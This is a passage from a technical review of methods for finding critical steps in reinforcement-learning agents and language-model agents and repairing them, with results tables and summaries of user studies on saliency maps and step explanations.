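When the reward is correct and the policy is at fault, the easiest repair is a rule that overrides the policy in certain states. Yu and colleagues tried this on their cryptocurrency-mining agent. Random actions had improved the return in only two of the five states they tested, so they used random actions in both of those states and left the policy unchanged elsewhere. The average reward rose by 0.301, less than the sum of the two separate gains, 0.458.

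It was hard to tell from the states alone which ones needed repair. Each state consists of three numbers: the length of the agent's private chain of blocks, the length of the public chain, and the status of the fork between them. A random action raised the reward in [4, 3, 2] but lowered it in [4, 3, 0], which differs only in fork status. Yu and colleagues used the scores to narrow the search to five states, but they still had to test each one.

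A random action is also a crude correction. The agent has four possible actions, so a developer could test every alternative in both states in at most six experiments and keep the best. Yu and colleagues note that this kind of search is impractical when the agent has many actions or continuous controls.

Guo and colleagues used EDGE to build a larger set of rules automatically:

1. Collect episodes that the agent lost, and find the five most important consecutive steps in each.
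2. Replay each episode ten times with random actions at those steps.
3. Whenever a replay ends in a win, save the states and random actions from those steps in a table.
4. When the agent plays again, use the saved action if the current state is in the table, and otherwise follow the policy.

Over 500 games, the agent's win rate rose by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shootout between two simulated humanoids. Some of the tables that Guo and colleagues built from other methods' scores lowered the win rate, by as much as 3.66 points, in Pong.

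A table can do harm partly because a replay can win by chance, whatever the random actions were, as happened after the corridor agent's unlucky turn. The table may then replace good actions with bad ones. The developer can reduce this risk by saving an action only if, over repeated replays, it leads to a win clearly more often than the policy's own action does.

Cheng and colleagues later tried the same repair in two of these games while testing StateMask. The gain was zero in both games with EDGE's scores, and ranged from zero to 0.75 points with the other scores they tried, including StateMask's own. They attribute the weak results to the quality of the table. Under Guo and colleagues' rule for these games, two states count as the same only if the differences across all their sensor readings add up to less than 0.0001. Each observation has 380 readings, so the agent may rarely have met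 a state in the table.

The repair that produced the largest improvement in the EDGE paper changed what the agent saw rather than what it did. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, an opponent had learned to beat the runner by falling over in a way that made the runner stumble. EDGE gave those moments high scores in the games the runner lost, but not in the games it won. Guo and colleagues suspected that seeing the opponent was causing the runner to lose, so they hid the opponent from it at the critical steps. The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 percentage points, compared with 8.5 to 25.4 points when four other methods were used to choose the steps.

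The step scores showed when to intervene, but the researchers had to work out which part of the observation to remove. Before using this repair, a developer would also need to test the runner against ordinary opponents, because it has to see them to dodge them.

### Retraining from critical steps

A developer who doesn't know the correct action can let the agent search for it. She restores the simulator to a critical step and resumes training from there.

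Yu and colleagues retrained a driving agent on the steps that AIRS scored highest. Its success rate over 500 runs rose from 80% to 100%, its average reward rose from 278.94 to 298.90, and its average penalty for collisions and traffic violations fell from 0.1 to 0. These results compare only the agent before and after retraining, and the extra training might have helped whichever steps it started from.

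Cheng and colleagues' repair with StateMask replays an episode up to its most important stretch and trains the policy from there to the end of the game. They left out three games in which the agent was already nearly perfect. In four of the others, they reported these changes in win rate, in percentage points:

| Game | EDGE | V alone | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1.13 | +0.53 | +1.47 | +1.87 |
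| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +0.07 | +1.07 | +0.12 | +2.42 |
| Connect 4 | +2.00 | +1.47 | +1.33 | +2.40 |
| DouDizhu | +0.00 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.47 |

StateMask led in every game, but its gains were tiny compared with the damage from random actions in the tests described earlier. That damage reached 84.9 points in Pong with only 10% of the steps randomised.

Part of the reason is that a strong agent's reward can fall much further than it can rise. The Pong agent's average reward was 0.906, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so even a perfect repair could have raised its win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. StateMask's gain was about a fifth of that.

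The same argument applies to a single step. Let $\bar Q$ be the plain average of the Q-values, as before. The gap between the best action and an average one then has two parts:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s) \;=\; \underbrace{V(s) - \bar Q(s)}_{\text{loss from a random action}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_a Q(s,a) - V(s)}_{\text{room for improvement}}$$

In the corridor, a score that ignores the sign is 0.4 at every fork. But a better policy could gain only 0.1 where the mark and the arrow agree, and 0.9 where they disagree. A developer choosing where to retrain should therefore estimate the possible gain directly, by replaying the step with each alternative action.

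Retraining can gain little even when an agent has room to improve. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, three methods each cut the win rate by 61.9 points when they randomised 30% of the steps, which suggests that the runner had been winning about 62% of its games and that its win rate fell to zero. It therefore had about 38 points to gain, but retraining with StateMask gained only 2.42 points. The steps were important, but resuming training there did not lead the agent to much better actions.

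Weaker agents improved much more. Cheng and colleagues repeated the repair on their four agents that played below their best. With StateMask, the gains were 10.3 points in Kick-And-Defend, 13.6 in Pong, 37.6 in Connect 4 and 69.0 in the board game Breakthrough. But in Breakthrough, retraining from the steps the other three methods chose gained 65.8 to 68.8 points. The choice of steps hardly mattered there, probably because a half-trained agent benefits from almost any further training.

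### Comparing critical steps with random ones

To find out whether the explanation helped, a developer has to give another copy of the agent the same retraining from randomly chosen steps. Cheng and colleagues did this in RICE. Their method also differs from the StateMask repair in two ways. The agent begins only some of its training episodes at a critical state and the rest at the normal start of the task. It also receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

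$$R' = R + \lambda\,\big\|f(s_{t+1}) - \hat f(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Here f is a network with fixed random weights, and $\hat f$ is a second network that learns to predict its output. The prediction error, and therefore the bonus, shrinks as $\hat f$ trains on similar states.

The table gives the average reward after each kind of retraining, except for the malware task, where it gives the success rate. Higher values are better, including where they are negative.

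| Task | Before | Ordinary training continued | Critical states only | RICE from random states | RICE from critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d (robot) | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher (robot) | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
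| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Malware | 42.2% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |

In the four simulated robots, using random states produced 86% to 94% of the gain from using critical states. A developer who compared the agents only before and after the extra training would have credited the explanation with an improvement that came almost entirely from the training itself.

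The explanation contributed much more in the other four tasks. In driving, RICE gained 6.7 from critical states and only 1.4 from random ones, and in network defence random states made the agent worse. The malware result is less certain, because the 9-point difference is about as large as the standard deviations Cheng and colleagues report. It isn't clear why the two groups of tasks differ. A robot's gait may depend on similar decisions throughout the episode, so that almost any starting point provides useful practice, while a driving episode may depend on a few moments.

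The "critical states only" column shows results for the StateMask repair, using states selected by RICE's mask network. In driving and network defence, the agent performed worse after this repair than before it. Cheng and colleagues say the AIRS repair works the same way, so AIRS's perfect score in driving may not carry over to other driving tasks.

They blame overfitting, which they examined in a separate experiment on malware. The original agent succeeded in 33.8% of runs, and ordinary further training raised this to 38.8%. An agent retrained only from critical states succeeded in 50.8% of runs that began at such states, but in only 36.2% of runs from the normal start. Some of that difference may arise because critical states are closer to success, which can't be checked without a figure for the original agent from those states. But the retrained agent also almost never took the action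 it used to prefer, even from the normal start.

Starting some training episodes at critical states and the rest at normal starting states raised the success rate to 58.4%, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised it to 68.2%. Across the tasks tested, results were usually best when a quarter or half of the episodes started at critical states.

RICE needs a reasonably capable agent to start from. Cheng and colleagues tested it in Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, with an agent that rarely left its starting point. The agent's episodes contained no useful states to return to, so only the exploration bonus could help. Cheng and colleagues also note that the agent may already take the best action in a critical state, so more practice there would add little. They propose filtering out such states, which would make the ranking better reflect where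 the agent can improve.

### Repairing the corridor agent

Retraining from the critical step would make the corridor agent's fault worse. In the original training corridor, the mark and the arrow always agree. If the developer resumes training at the fork, the agent can raise its success rate from 0.9 towards 1 just by following the mark more strictly. Its success rate at forks where the mark and the arrow disagree would then fall from 0.1 towards 0.

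The developer needs the observation map to see what to change in the training data. If she places the mark at random, it agrees with the arrow only half the time, so an agent that follows the mark succeeds in half of the episodes, while one that follows the arrow succeeds in all of them. Further training then rewards the agent for using the arrow. She can tell from the step scores that this training should focus on forks instead of lamps, with some episodes starting at the beginning of the corridor.

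Afterwards, she should test all four combinations of mark and arrow again, and measure the return at forks she didn't use for retraining. An agent that has stopped using the mark may have learned another cue that happens to agree with the arrow, such as a shadow on the wall, and its success rate in the retraining corridor would not show this.

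## What people learn from each kind of explanation

The corridor developer may have to show her findings to a colleague who will maintain the agent, or to a manager who decides whether to use it. An explanation can pass every test against the network and still mislead them. Several research groups have tested what volunteers learn from explanations, but the groups measured different things.

Some studies asked people which explanation they preferred. Others asked people to predict the agent's next action, or tested whether they could say what was wrong with the agent. In the corridor example, a colleague might prefer the map that highlights the arrow and correctly predict the agent's usual turn at every training fork, but he would not have diagnosed the fault until he could say that the agent follows the arrow.

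### Which explanation people prefer

Cheng and colleagues surveyed 41 people for their StateMask paper, recruiting them by convenience sampling (taking whoever is easy to reach). About 29% were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it, and 20% had never heard of it. Participants watched videos of Kick-And-Defend with critical steps identified by StateMask, EDGE, the lazy gap or V alone, and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask got 71% of the votes for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one.

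Random choices would have given each of the four methods about 25%, so the preference is clear. Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask helps people understand an agent's policy better, but the survey didn't test whether participants understood the policy.

Viewers can also reject a correct explanation because it doesn't match their intuition. In the StarCraft II game described earlier, StateMask gave low scores to the final attack because the opponent had no army left. Many viewers would probably expect the attack to be decisive and vote for a method that highlighted it. This problem is probably worst for faulty agents, because their critical steps are the most likely to surprise viewers. StateMask did get fewer votes for the weaker agent, but only by about five people.

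In the supplement to their EDGE paper, Guo and colleagues asked a more specific question. They showed 30 people the same episodes with EDGE's step scores and with the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and asked which explanation was more helpful for understanding why the agent won or lost. EDGE got 21 votes. The paper gives a p-value of 0.008, which is the probability of more than 21 votes if people chose at random. The p-value should also count exactly 21 votes, which raises it to 0.021. This is still fairly strong evidence of a preference.

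It makes sense that people preferred step scores for a question about the result of an episode. But the participants did not have to say why the agent had lost, so the study doesn't show that EDGE helped them find the reason.

### Predicting the next action

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had taken an AI course, could predict an agent's actions. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of the map at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted the target, then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars (a form of reward decomposition) or both.

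Participants saw each explanation only after making their prediction, so it could help them only with later predictions. Their accuracy varied widely between decision points, and no group improved over the session. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

At three decision points, participants who saw both explanations were the least accurate and those who saw neither were the most accurate. At one of these points, a participant who saw neither correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some who saw both tried to account for everything they had seen. Participants who saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

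At four other decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for an explanation to help. The same limit may have affected a 2018 Pac-Man study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, in which maps that highlighted whole objects were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting what the agent would do. The researchers suggest testing maps on situations that people can't easily predict from a screenshot. Anderson and colleagues' results suggest that maps may not be enough in those situations either.

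### Finding the fault

The best evidence that saliency maps can help people diagnose a fault comes from the agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained with hint pixels. They showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The faulty agent relied on the hints, which the control agent could not do. Before seeing the maps, 21 students said that the faulty agent was watching the ball, and after seeing them, 21 said it was watching the hint pixels.

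This fault was easy to recognise, though, and the same students watched the videos first without maps and then with them, so some might have noticed more the second time anyway.

With the maps, 18 students said that the control agent had the more robust strategy, 8 chose the faulty agent and 5 couldn't tell. At least three students must therefore have named the hint pixels without concluding that the control agent was more robust.

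In the strategy game, the agent had a fault that nobody had planted. It predicted large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it attacked an enemy. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the training algorithm, which had learned from random exploratory attacks that sometimes hit friendly units. After training, the agent no longer attacked at random, but its estimates still included the penalties from those attacks.

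Eight participants described this fault in their final account of how the agent worked. All eight had seen reward bars, and they made up roughly one in eight of the people who had. A saliency map alone would have been unlikely to reveal the fault, which was in how much reward the agent expected. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen saliency maps.

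Anderson and colleagues also graded people's full descriptions of the agent. Those who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), although seeing both had made some predictions worse. Explanations can therefore help people describe an agent in general without helping them predict its next move.

### Important moments compared with heat maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison between the two kinds of explanation in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, a different study from the saliency benchmark discussed earlier. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned from the ordinary score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost extra reward when a ghost ate it.

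They then recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them five short clips of each agent, combined into one video. About half of the participants saw important moments, where the best action's Q-value was far above the second-best action's. The rest saw randomly chosen moments. About half of each group also saw a green heat map over the game.

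Participants selected up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. They also chose the better player from each pair of agents, with a small bonus for each correct answer. Huber and colleagues hid the game score so that nobody could use it to judge the agents.

| | Random moments | Random moments, heat map | Important moments | Important moments, heat map |
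|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for selecting objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices of the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Showing important moments significantly improved the object scores, with or without a heat map. It also helped people choose the better agent when there was no heat map, but with heat maps the improvement from 65% to 71% wasn't significant. Adding a heat map didn't significantly improve any of the results.

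The heat maps may even have done harm. When people saw random moments, adding heat maps halved the average object score. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.07. Such a test would also roughly double the p-values of their two most encouraging results for heat maps, which were already above 0.05. Those results were the rise from 54% to 65% in the table and, when people saw important moments, a rise in the average score for written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13.

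The way Huber and colleagues graded the objects may explain some of the harm. They based the correct answers largely on what each agent earned rewards for, but the heat maps mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man. Someone who read the map correctly could therefore have left out the power pills and lost a point. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not look at its goals the way a person would.

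Randomising the network's weights showed that the study's heat maps depended too little on the network's last layers to distinguish between actions. The study is therefore weaker evidence against heat maps that focus on the chosen action, such as SARFA's.

Many participants seem to have ignored the heat maps. They mentioned the highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their object choices, and even less often when comparing agents. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread highlighting as a sign that the agent was considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important.

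Experience with AI may affect how much heat maps help. Among the 17 people who had studied or researched AI and completed the comparison task, those who saw important moments with heat maps got an average of 2.5 out of 3 comparisons right, while those who saw the moments alone got 1.6. But these groups had only four and five people, so the difference is only a reason to run a larger test.

Guo and colleagues also compared step scores with heat maps on a task that had a correct answer. They gave 15 people EDGE's explanations and another 15 the blur maps, then asked which of two You-Shall-Not-Pass agents was well trained and which had overfitted to a single opponent. Eleven in the EDGE group and ten in the blur-map group answered correctly. No group saw the episodes without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either method helped.

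### Showing an explanation to other people

These studies all date from 2023 or earlier, and none had working developers debug an agent. A 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues cites the hint-pixel and StateMask studies as its examples of evaluating explanations with people. Only one of the two tested whether people could identify a fault.

| Study | Preference | Prediction | Diagnosis | Other tasks |
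|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | | | What the faulty agent was watching | Choosing the more robust agent |
| *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* | | Pac-Man's behaviour | | Matching maps to game situations |
| Anderson and colleagues | | The agent's next target | Unprompted mentions of a fault | Describing the strategy |
| Huber and colleagues | Satisfaction ratings | | | Selecting objects, describing the strategy, choosing the better agent |
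| Guo and colleagues | Which explanation helps more with wins and losses | | | Choosing the well-trained agent |
| Cheng and colleagues (StateMask) | Which explanation matches intuition | | | |

Five clips of important moments are a reasonable start for someone who needs a general idea of how an agent behaves. Huber and colleagues used five, as did Amir and Amir in their 2018 HIGHLIGHTS experiments, in which 88 people compared Pac-Man agents of different quality. In both studies, important moments worked better than random ones. Neither study tried other numbers of clips, so five may not be the best choice. Removing nearly identical clips is also a good idea, since a version of HIGHLIGHTS that did this gave better results than the original.

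Each clip needs some context, because a single action means little without what led to it. Amir and Amir showed 40 time steps per clip, ending 10 steps after the important step. Huber and colleagues showed 10 steps before and 10 after, or just under three seconds of video. Neither study compared different clip lengths.

A developer explaining a single failure may need to look at more of the steps before the highest-scoring one, because step scores can peak after the real mistake, as they did in the lost Pong rallies.

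The developer should probably leave the heat map out at first and let people ask for it. Anderson and colleagues and Huber and colleagues both suggest giving extra information on demand, to avoid overwhelming people. A still image may be easier to read than a moving heat map, which some of Huber and colleagues' participants found hard to follow. The developer should add a sentence saying what she found when she changed the highlighted feature, so that viewers don't have to guess what the colours mean. If people need to know what the agent expected to gain, reward bars may be more useful. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) pairs them with clips of selected moments for this reason, after Huber and colleagues' disappointing results with heat maps.

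The developer can then check what her colleague has learned by asking him which way the agent will turn at a fork with a floor mark and a right-pointing arrow. If he says it will turn left because of the mark, he has understood the fault.

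## Explaining language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

The corridor agent chooses between two actions at each step, whereas a language-model agent that handles airline bookings can write any message or call any tool with any arguments, and may act dozens of times before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Cheng and colleagues, in their 2025 survey, called the explainability of reinforcement learning for language models an open challenge. Researchers have since proposed ways to answer both of the developer's questions for such agents, although they designed many of these methods mainly to improve training.

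The observation is now the text so far, which includes the instructions, the user's messages and the results of tool calls. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from malicious instructions hidden in text they retrieve, defines an action as an optional message plus a set of tool calls. The return is often a single score at the end, such as 1 if the booking is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model writes each action one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

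$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_j \pi(a^j \mid s, a^{<j})$$

The observation also includes the agent's earlier messages and tool calls, word for word. A list of the earlier steps that led the agent to cancel a booking is observation-based because it explains an action, although it looks like a reward-based explanation. To explain the return, the developer still has to find out how the final score would have changed if the agent had acted differently.

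### Which parts of the text drove an action

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score an agent's context in two stages. They split it into components, such as a user message or a tool result, and reveal these to the model in order. Each component's score is the amount it adds to the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

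The method then scores the sentences inside the top components. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action less likely and the sentence alone makes the action likely.

In one test, a financial-assistant agent recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be extremely frugal. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. No step had failed, so a search for errors might have found nothing.

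The simplest alternative is to remove one component at a time from the full context, as with the features of the corridor. This can give different scores from revealing the components in order. Suppose the agent cancels a booking with probability 0.9 if it has seen at least one of two messages, and 0.1 otherwise. Revealing the messages in order gives the first a score of 2.2 and the second 0, while removing them one at a time gives both 0. If the agent must see both messages to cancel with probability 0.9, revealing them in order gives the first 0 and the second 2.2, while removing them one at a time gives both 2.2.

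*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on about 1,350 episodes, each labelled with the component that was the main cause of the agent's final behaviour. The table shows how often each approach ranked that component first, and how removal performed when the cause came immediately before the behaviour and when it came earlier.

| Behaviour | Revealing in order | Removing one | Removing one, cause just before | Removing one, cause further back |
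|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the user's task | 62% | 37% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusing an unsafe request | 15% | 70% | 95% | 45% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because those cases had only two components to choose from. Chen and colleagues suggest that distant causes are harder to find because the steps in between are also plausible explanations. Redundancy probably contributes too. In the chair example, the agent retold the laptop story in its own later message, so deleting the user's version would have left a copy in the context.

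### How researchers tested these scores

Qian and colleagues built eight test episodes and asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have caused the action. They counted only the sentences that all five marked. Their method ranked one of these first in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for removing sentences one at a time. These percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16 cases, so the difference may be only two cases. Chen and colleagues used language models to help write their labels, and acknowledge that some episodes have more than one plausible explanation.

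Both tests measure agreement with a reader's account of the episode, so they have the same weakness as comparing saliency maps with expert opinion.

The method in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) takes a question as well as an action, because one action can have several explanations. For example, when an airline agent cancels a reservation, the company's policy and the user's confirmation explain why it chose to cancel, while the user's first request explains where it got the reservation number.

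It doesn't need access to the agent's model. A small, separate model compares the agent's action with an alternative that leaves out whatever the question is about, such as proceeding without that reservation number. If J is the small model's preference for the real action, the score of token i is

$$w_i = \left\| \nabla_{e_i} J \right\|_1 \exp\!\left(\frac{R_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where $e_i$ is the token's numerical representation, $R_i$ is its similarity to the question and τ sets how much that similarity counts.

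The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while removing each part of the history in turn takes an average of 41 forward passes. With one small model, it ranked the correct source first for 57% of questions, compared with 38% for the best competing method. With another, it did worse than removal, at 38% compared with 45%. A system that combined three small models and used a larger one to settle disagreements reached 64.5%, while the strongest general-purpose model tested reached 60.4%.

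*LMLineage* (2026) describes a system that matches each sentence the agent writes to the passages in its input that are closest in meaning, without measuring influence on any model. The matching takes about a second per turn.

Both methods would give a transcript the same scores whichever network had written it, so they would fail the weight-scrambling test by design. Liu and colleagues say that they trace the visible history and not the model's internal computation. Their scores can help an auditor find where the information in an action could have come from, but they can't show that the agent took it from there.

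The developer can test whether a suspected sentence affected the agent's action by deleting or changing it, keeping the rest of the context, and sampling the next action perhaps twenty times. She should also change any later passages that repeat the sentence. She should compare the tool calls rather than the probability of the exact wording, because the agent may make the same call with a different message. The test is safe even with live tools, because she can stop the agent before any call runs.

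All these methods work on language-model agents in general, so they don't show what reinforcement learning changed. To find that out, a developer would have to repeat the test on the model from before that training.

### Resampling an action

The replay test with random actions doesn't suit language-model agents. A random string of tokens is not a valid tool call, so almost every step would look critical. A random valid call, such as cancelling a stranger's booking, would be hardly more informative. The obvious substitute is another action the policy might have chosen.

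Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, did this with agents that answer questions by searching for information. They define the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the final reward when only the action at that state varies:

$$C(s) = \operatorname{std}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(\tau_{s,a'})\big]$$

Here $\tau_{s,a'}$ is the episode that follows if the agent takes action a′ and then always picks its most likely token. They measured 294 states from 70 tasks. In over half of them, resampling the action had almost no effect on the result. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the result was above 0.4. If the reward is 0 or 1, that means between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions led to success.

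The most critical states were generally those where the agent chose search terms or a web page to open. States where it summarised a page or wrote the final answer were less critical. Early steps also tended to matter more than later ones.

Sampling from the policy has a serious drawback for debugging. The corridor agent usually turns correctly where the mark and the arrow agree and wrongly where they disagree, yet the fork scores 0.3 in both cases. If the agent always followed the mark, the fork would score 0, because every sample would be the same turn. CARL's measure finds the steps where the agent's own variability affects the result, but misses mistakes the agent makes every time. To find those, the developer has to supply a different action or get one from another model.

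Measuring criticality this way takes a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues estimate it during training from the policy's uncertainty about its next action. Uncertainty was higher in critical states, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.42. Ignoring ties, the policy would be more uncertain in a randomly chosen critical state than in a randomly chosen uncritical one about 71% of the time. Uncertainty is useful for deciding where to focus training, but too unreliable to identify the step that decided a particular episode.

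The choice of states seemed to matter for training. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.4 when the agent explored alternatives at uncertain states and 56.2 when it explored them at random states.

### Separating the action from what follows

*Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a varying reward can mislead. In one set of episodes, the agent lacked a tool it needed and correctly declined to act every time. Its eventual reward still varied between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.477, because of what happened later.

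They separate the two sources of variation. Let z be a reward chosen for the step, x the context and Q(x, a) the average of z after action a. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(z \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_a\, Q(x,a)}_{\text{effect of the action}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid x, a)\big]}_{\text{later randomness}}$$

To estimate the two parts of the variance, they sample several actions from the same context, then continue the episode several times from each. In the corridor, the return has a variance of 0.09 at both the first gait and the fork. All of it comes from later randomness at the gait and from the action at the fork. CARL instead removes the model's random choices after the resampled action.

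A critical state in Critical-State RL must meet three conditions. The step's reward must capture how the action affects success on the whole task. Some available action must do better than a reference policy does on average. The average reward must also differ between the actions the agent might take. This definition is narrower than that of a critical step for game-playing agents, because it excludes steps where the agent already chooses perfectly, even if the outcome depends heavily on them.

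The definition was tested by training a Gemma model on different turns. In some tasks, a tool was missing at first and became available one turn later. The measured effect of the action was larger on the later turn. Training on that turn raised accuracy from 14% to 28.3%, while training on the earlier turn lowered it to 9.5%. In other tasks, the user left out a necessary detail until the next turn, and the measured effect was larger on the earlier turn. Training on the earlier turn raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3%, compared with 44.5% after training on the later turn.

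The first result is convincing because it held over four training runs, although the researchers ran each alternative only once. They say the second result only indicates a direction. For a Nemotron model, they trained the earlier turn even in the missing-tool tasks, so developers can't assume that a state that is critical for one model is critical for another.

### Removing a step and replaying the rest

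Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, ask whether a successful episode needed a step at all. Their procedure goes through the episode in order:

1. Remove the step, along with any later steps that become impossible without it.
2. Replay the remaining recorded actions in the environment.
3. If the task still succeeds, mark all the removed steps as redundant and leave them out from then on. Otherwise, mark the step as necessary.

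When a developer removes an unnecessary step, the steps that depend on it need to be removed too. Suppose a household agent opens a cabinet, makes a needless trip to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. If the developer removed only the return trip, the agent would still be in the bathroom and the task would fail.

The labels also depend on order. Either of the two button presses opens the same door, but the procedure marks the first as redundant and the second as necessary.

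The replay runs a fixed sequence of actions without querying the policy. If the agent looked in a drawer, found a key and later used it, the replay would still succeed if the look were removed, because the later actions already reflect what the agent learned. Wen and colleagues therefore test only actions that change the environment, and treat all information-gathering as necessary. That suits household tasks, but would leave most of a research agent's work unexamined. The method also can't explain a failure, since it starts from episodes that succeeded.

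### Finding the mistake by reading the transcript

When an episode fails, the developer usually wants to know where it went wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a decisive error as a step where a correct action would have turned failure into success, provided the rest of the episode also went correctly. The critical error is the earliest decisive error.

This definition assumes good decisions afterwards, whereas CARL's measure assumes the agent continues as usual. Under this definition, a step can therefore be the critical error even if correcting it would rarely have led this agent to succeed.

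TRAJDEBUG uses a language model to find errors by reading the transcript, without replaying anything. For each error, the model must quote both the mistaken statement or action and the text it contradicts. The system then checks whether the agent later corrected the error and whether it had lasting effects. Finally, the model chooses the critical error from those that still mattered at the end. The middle stage matters because long episodes contain many harmless mistakes. In 50 failed episodes, annotators found 381 errors, and the agents later repaired 62% of those that weren't critical.

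Qi and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's labels and counted only exact matches. The table lists the sources of episodes in order of average length, and compares TRAJDEBUG with asking the same language model directly for the critical step.

| Source of failed episodes | Average steps | Asking the model directly | TRAJDEBUG |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhoAndWhen, algorithm-generated | 9 | 42% | 48% |
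| GAIA | 29 | 33% | 39% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 29 | 43% | 53% |
| WhoAndWhen, hand-crafted | 52 | 17% | 22% |
| WebShop | 52 | 18% | 26% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 60 | 9% | 26% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 120 | 17% | 24% |

Accuracy falls as episodes get longer, though 24% is far better than choosing one of 120 steps at random. The labels are also less certain for long episodes. Three annotators agreed almost perfectly on the customer-service episodes (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on the coding ones (0.67). Stronger language models than those tested are now available and may do better.

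Qi and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were useful by adding the system's advice to the agent's instructions and letting it retry the tasks it had failed. Average success over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. With advice from a model that had only read the transcript, it rose to 87.3%, a difference of four tasks out of 264. They did not test retries without advice, so some of the gain may be luck on the second attempt.

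Advice from earlier failures also raised the success rate on new tasks by an average of 5.7 percentage points, while the simpler advice hardly helped. This is better evidence that the diagnoses contained something general, but the gain is only ten more tasks solved out of 176.

### Scoring actions in hindsight

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes RICL, which estimates an action's advantage without a value network. A second language model reads what happened after a step and writes feedback on it. RICL adds this feedback to the agent's prompt at that step and measures how the action's probability changes:

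$$A(s,a) \;\propto\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{feedback})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

up to a correction that is the same for every action in that state, where β is a scaling constant. If the agent is less likely to repeat an action after reading the feedback, the action gets a lower score.

The paper proves that, for any two policies, some reward function makes this formula a true advantage, but that function need not be the task's real one. If the feedback were wrong, the formula would give a consistent advantage for the wrong goal. A test in a small key-and-door world, where the true advantages could be calculated, provides more useful evidence. RICL needed about a hundredth as many samples there as averaging returns did. RICL requires a short list of possible actions, such as "turn left" and "move forward", so it wouldn't apply directly to an agent that writes free text.

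### What a developer can use on a finished agent

| Method | What it shows about a step | What it needs | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARL's resampling | How much the result varies with the agent's own choices there | An environment she can restart from that step | Training, but can explain a finished policy |
| Critical-State RL | Whether training on the step is likely to help | The same, plus a suitable reward for the step | Training |
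| TrajEvolve | Whether a successful episode needed it | An environment that can replay recorded actions | Training, but can find wasted steps in a finished run |
| TRAJDEBUG | Whether it was probably the mistake behind a failure | The transcript | Explaining a failed run |
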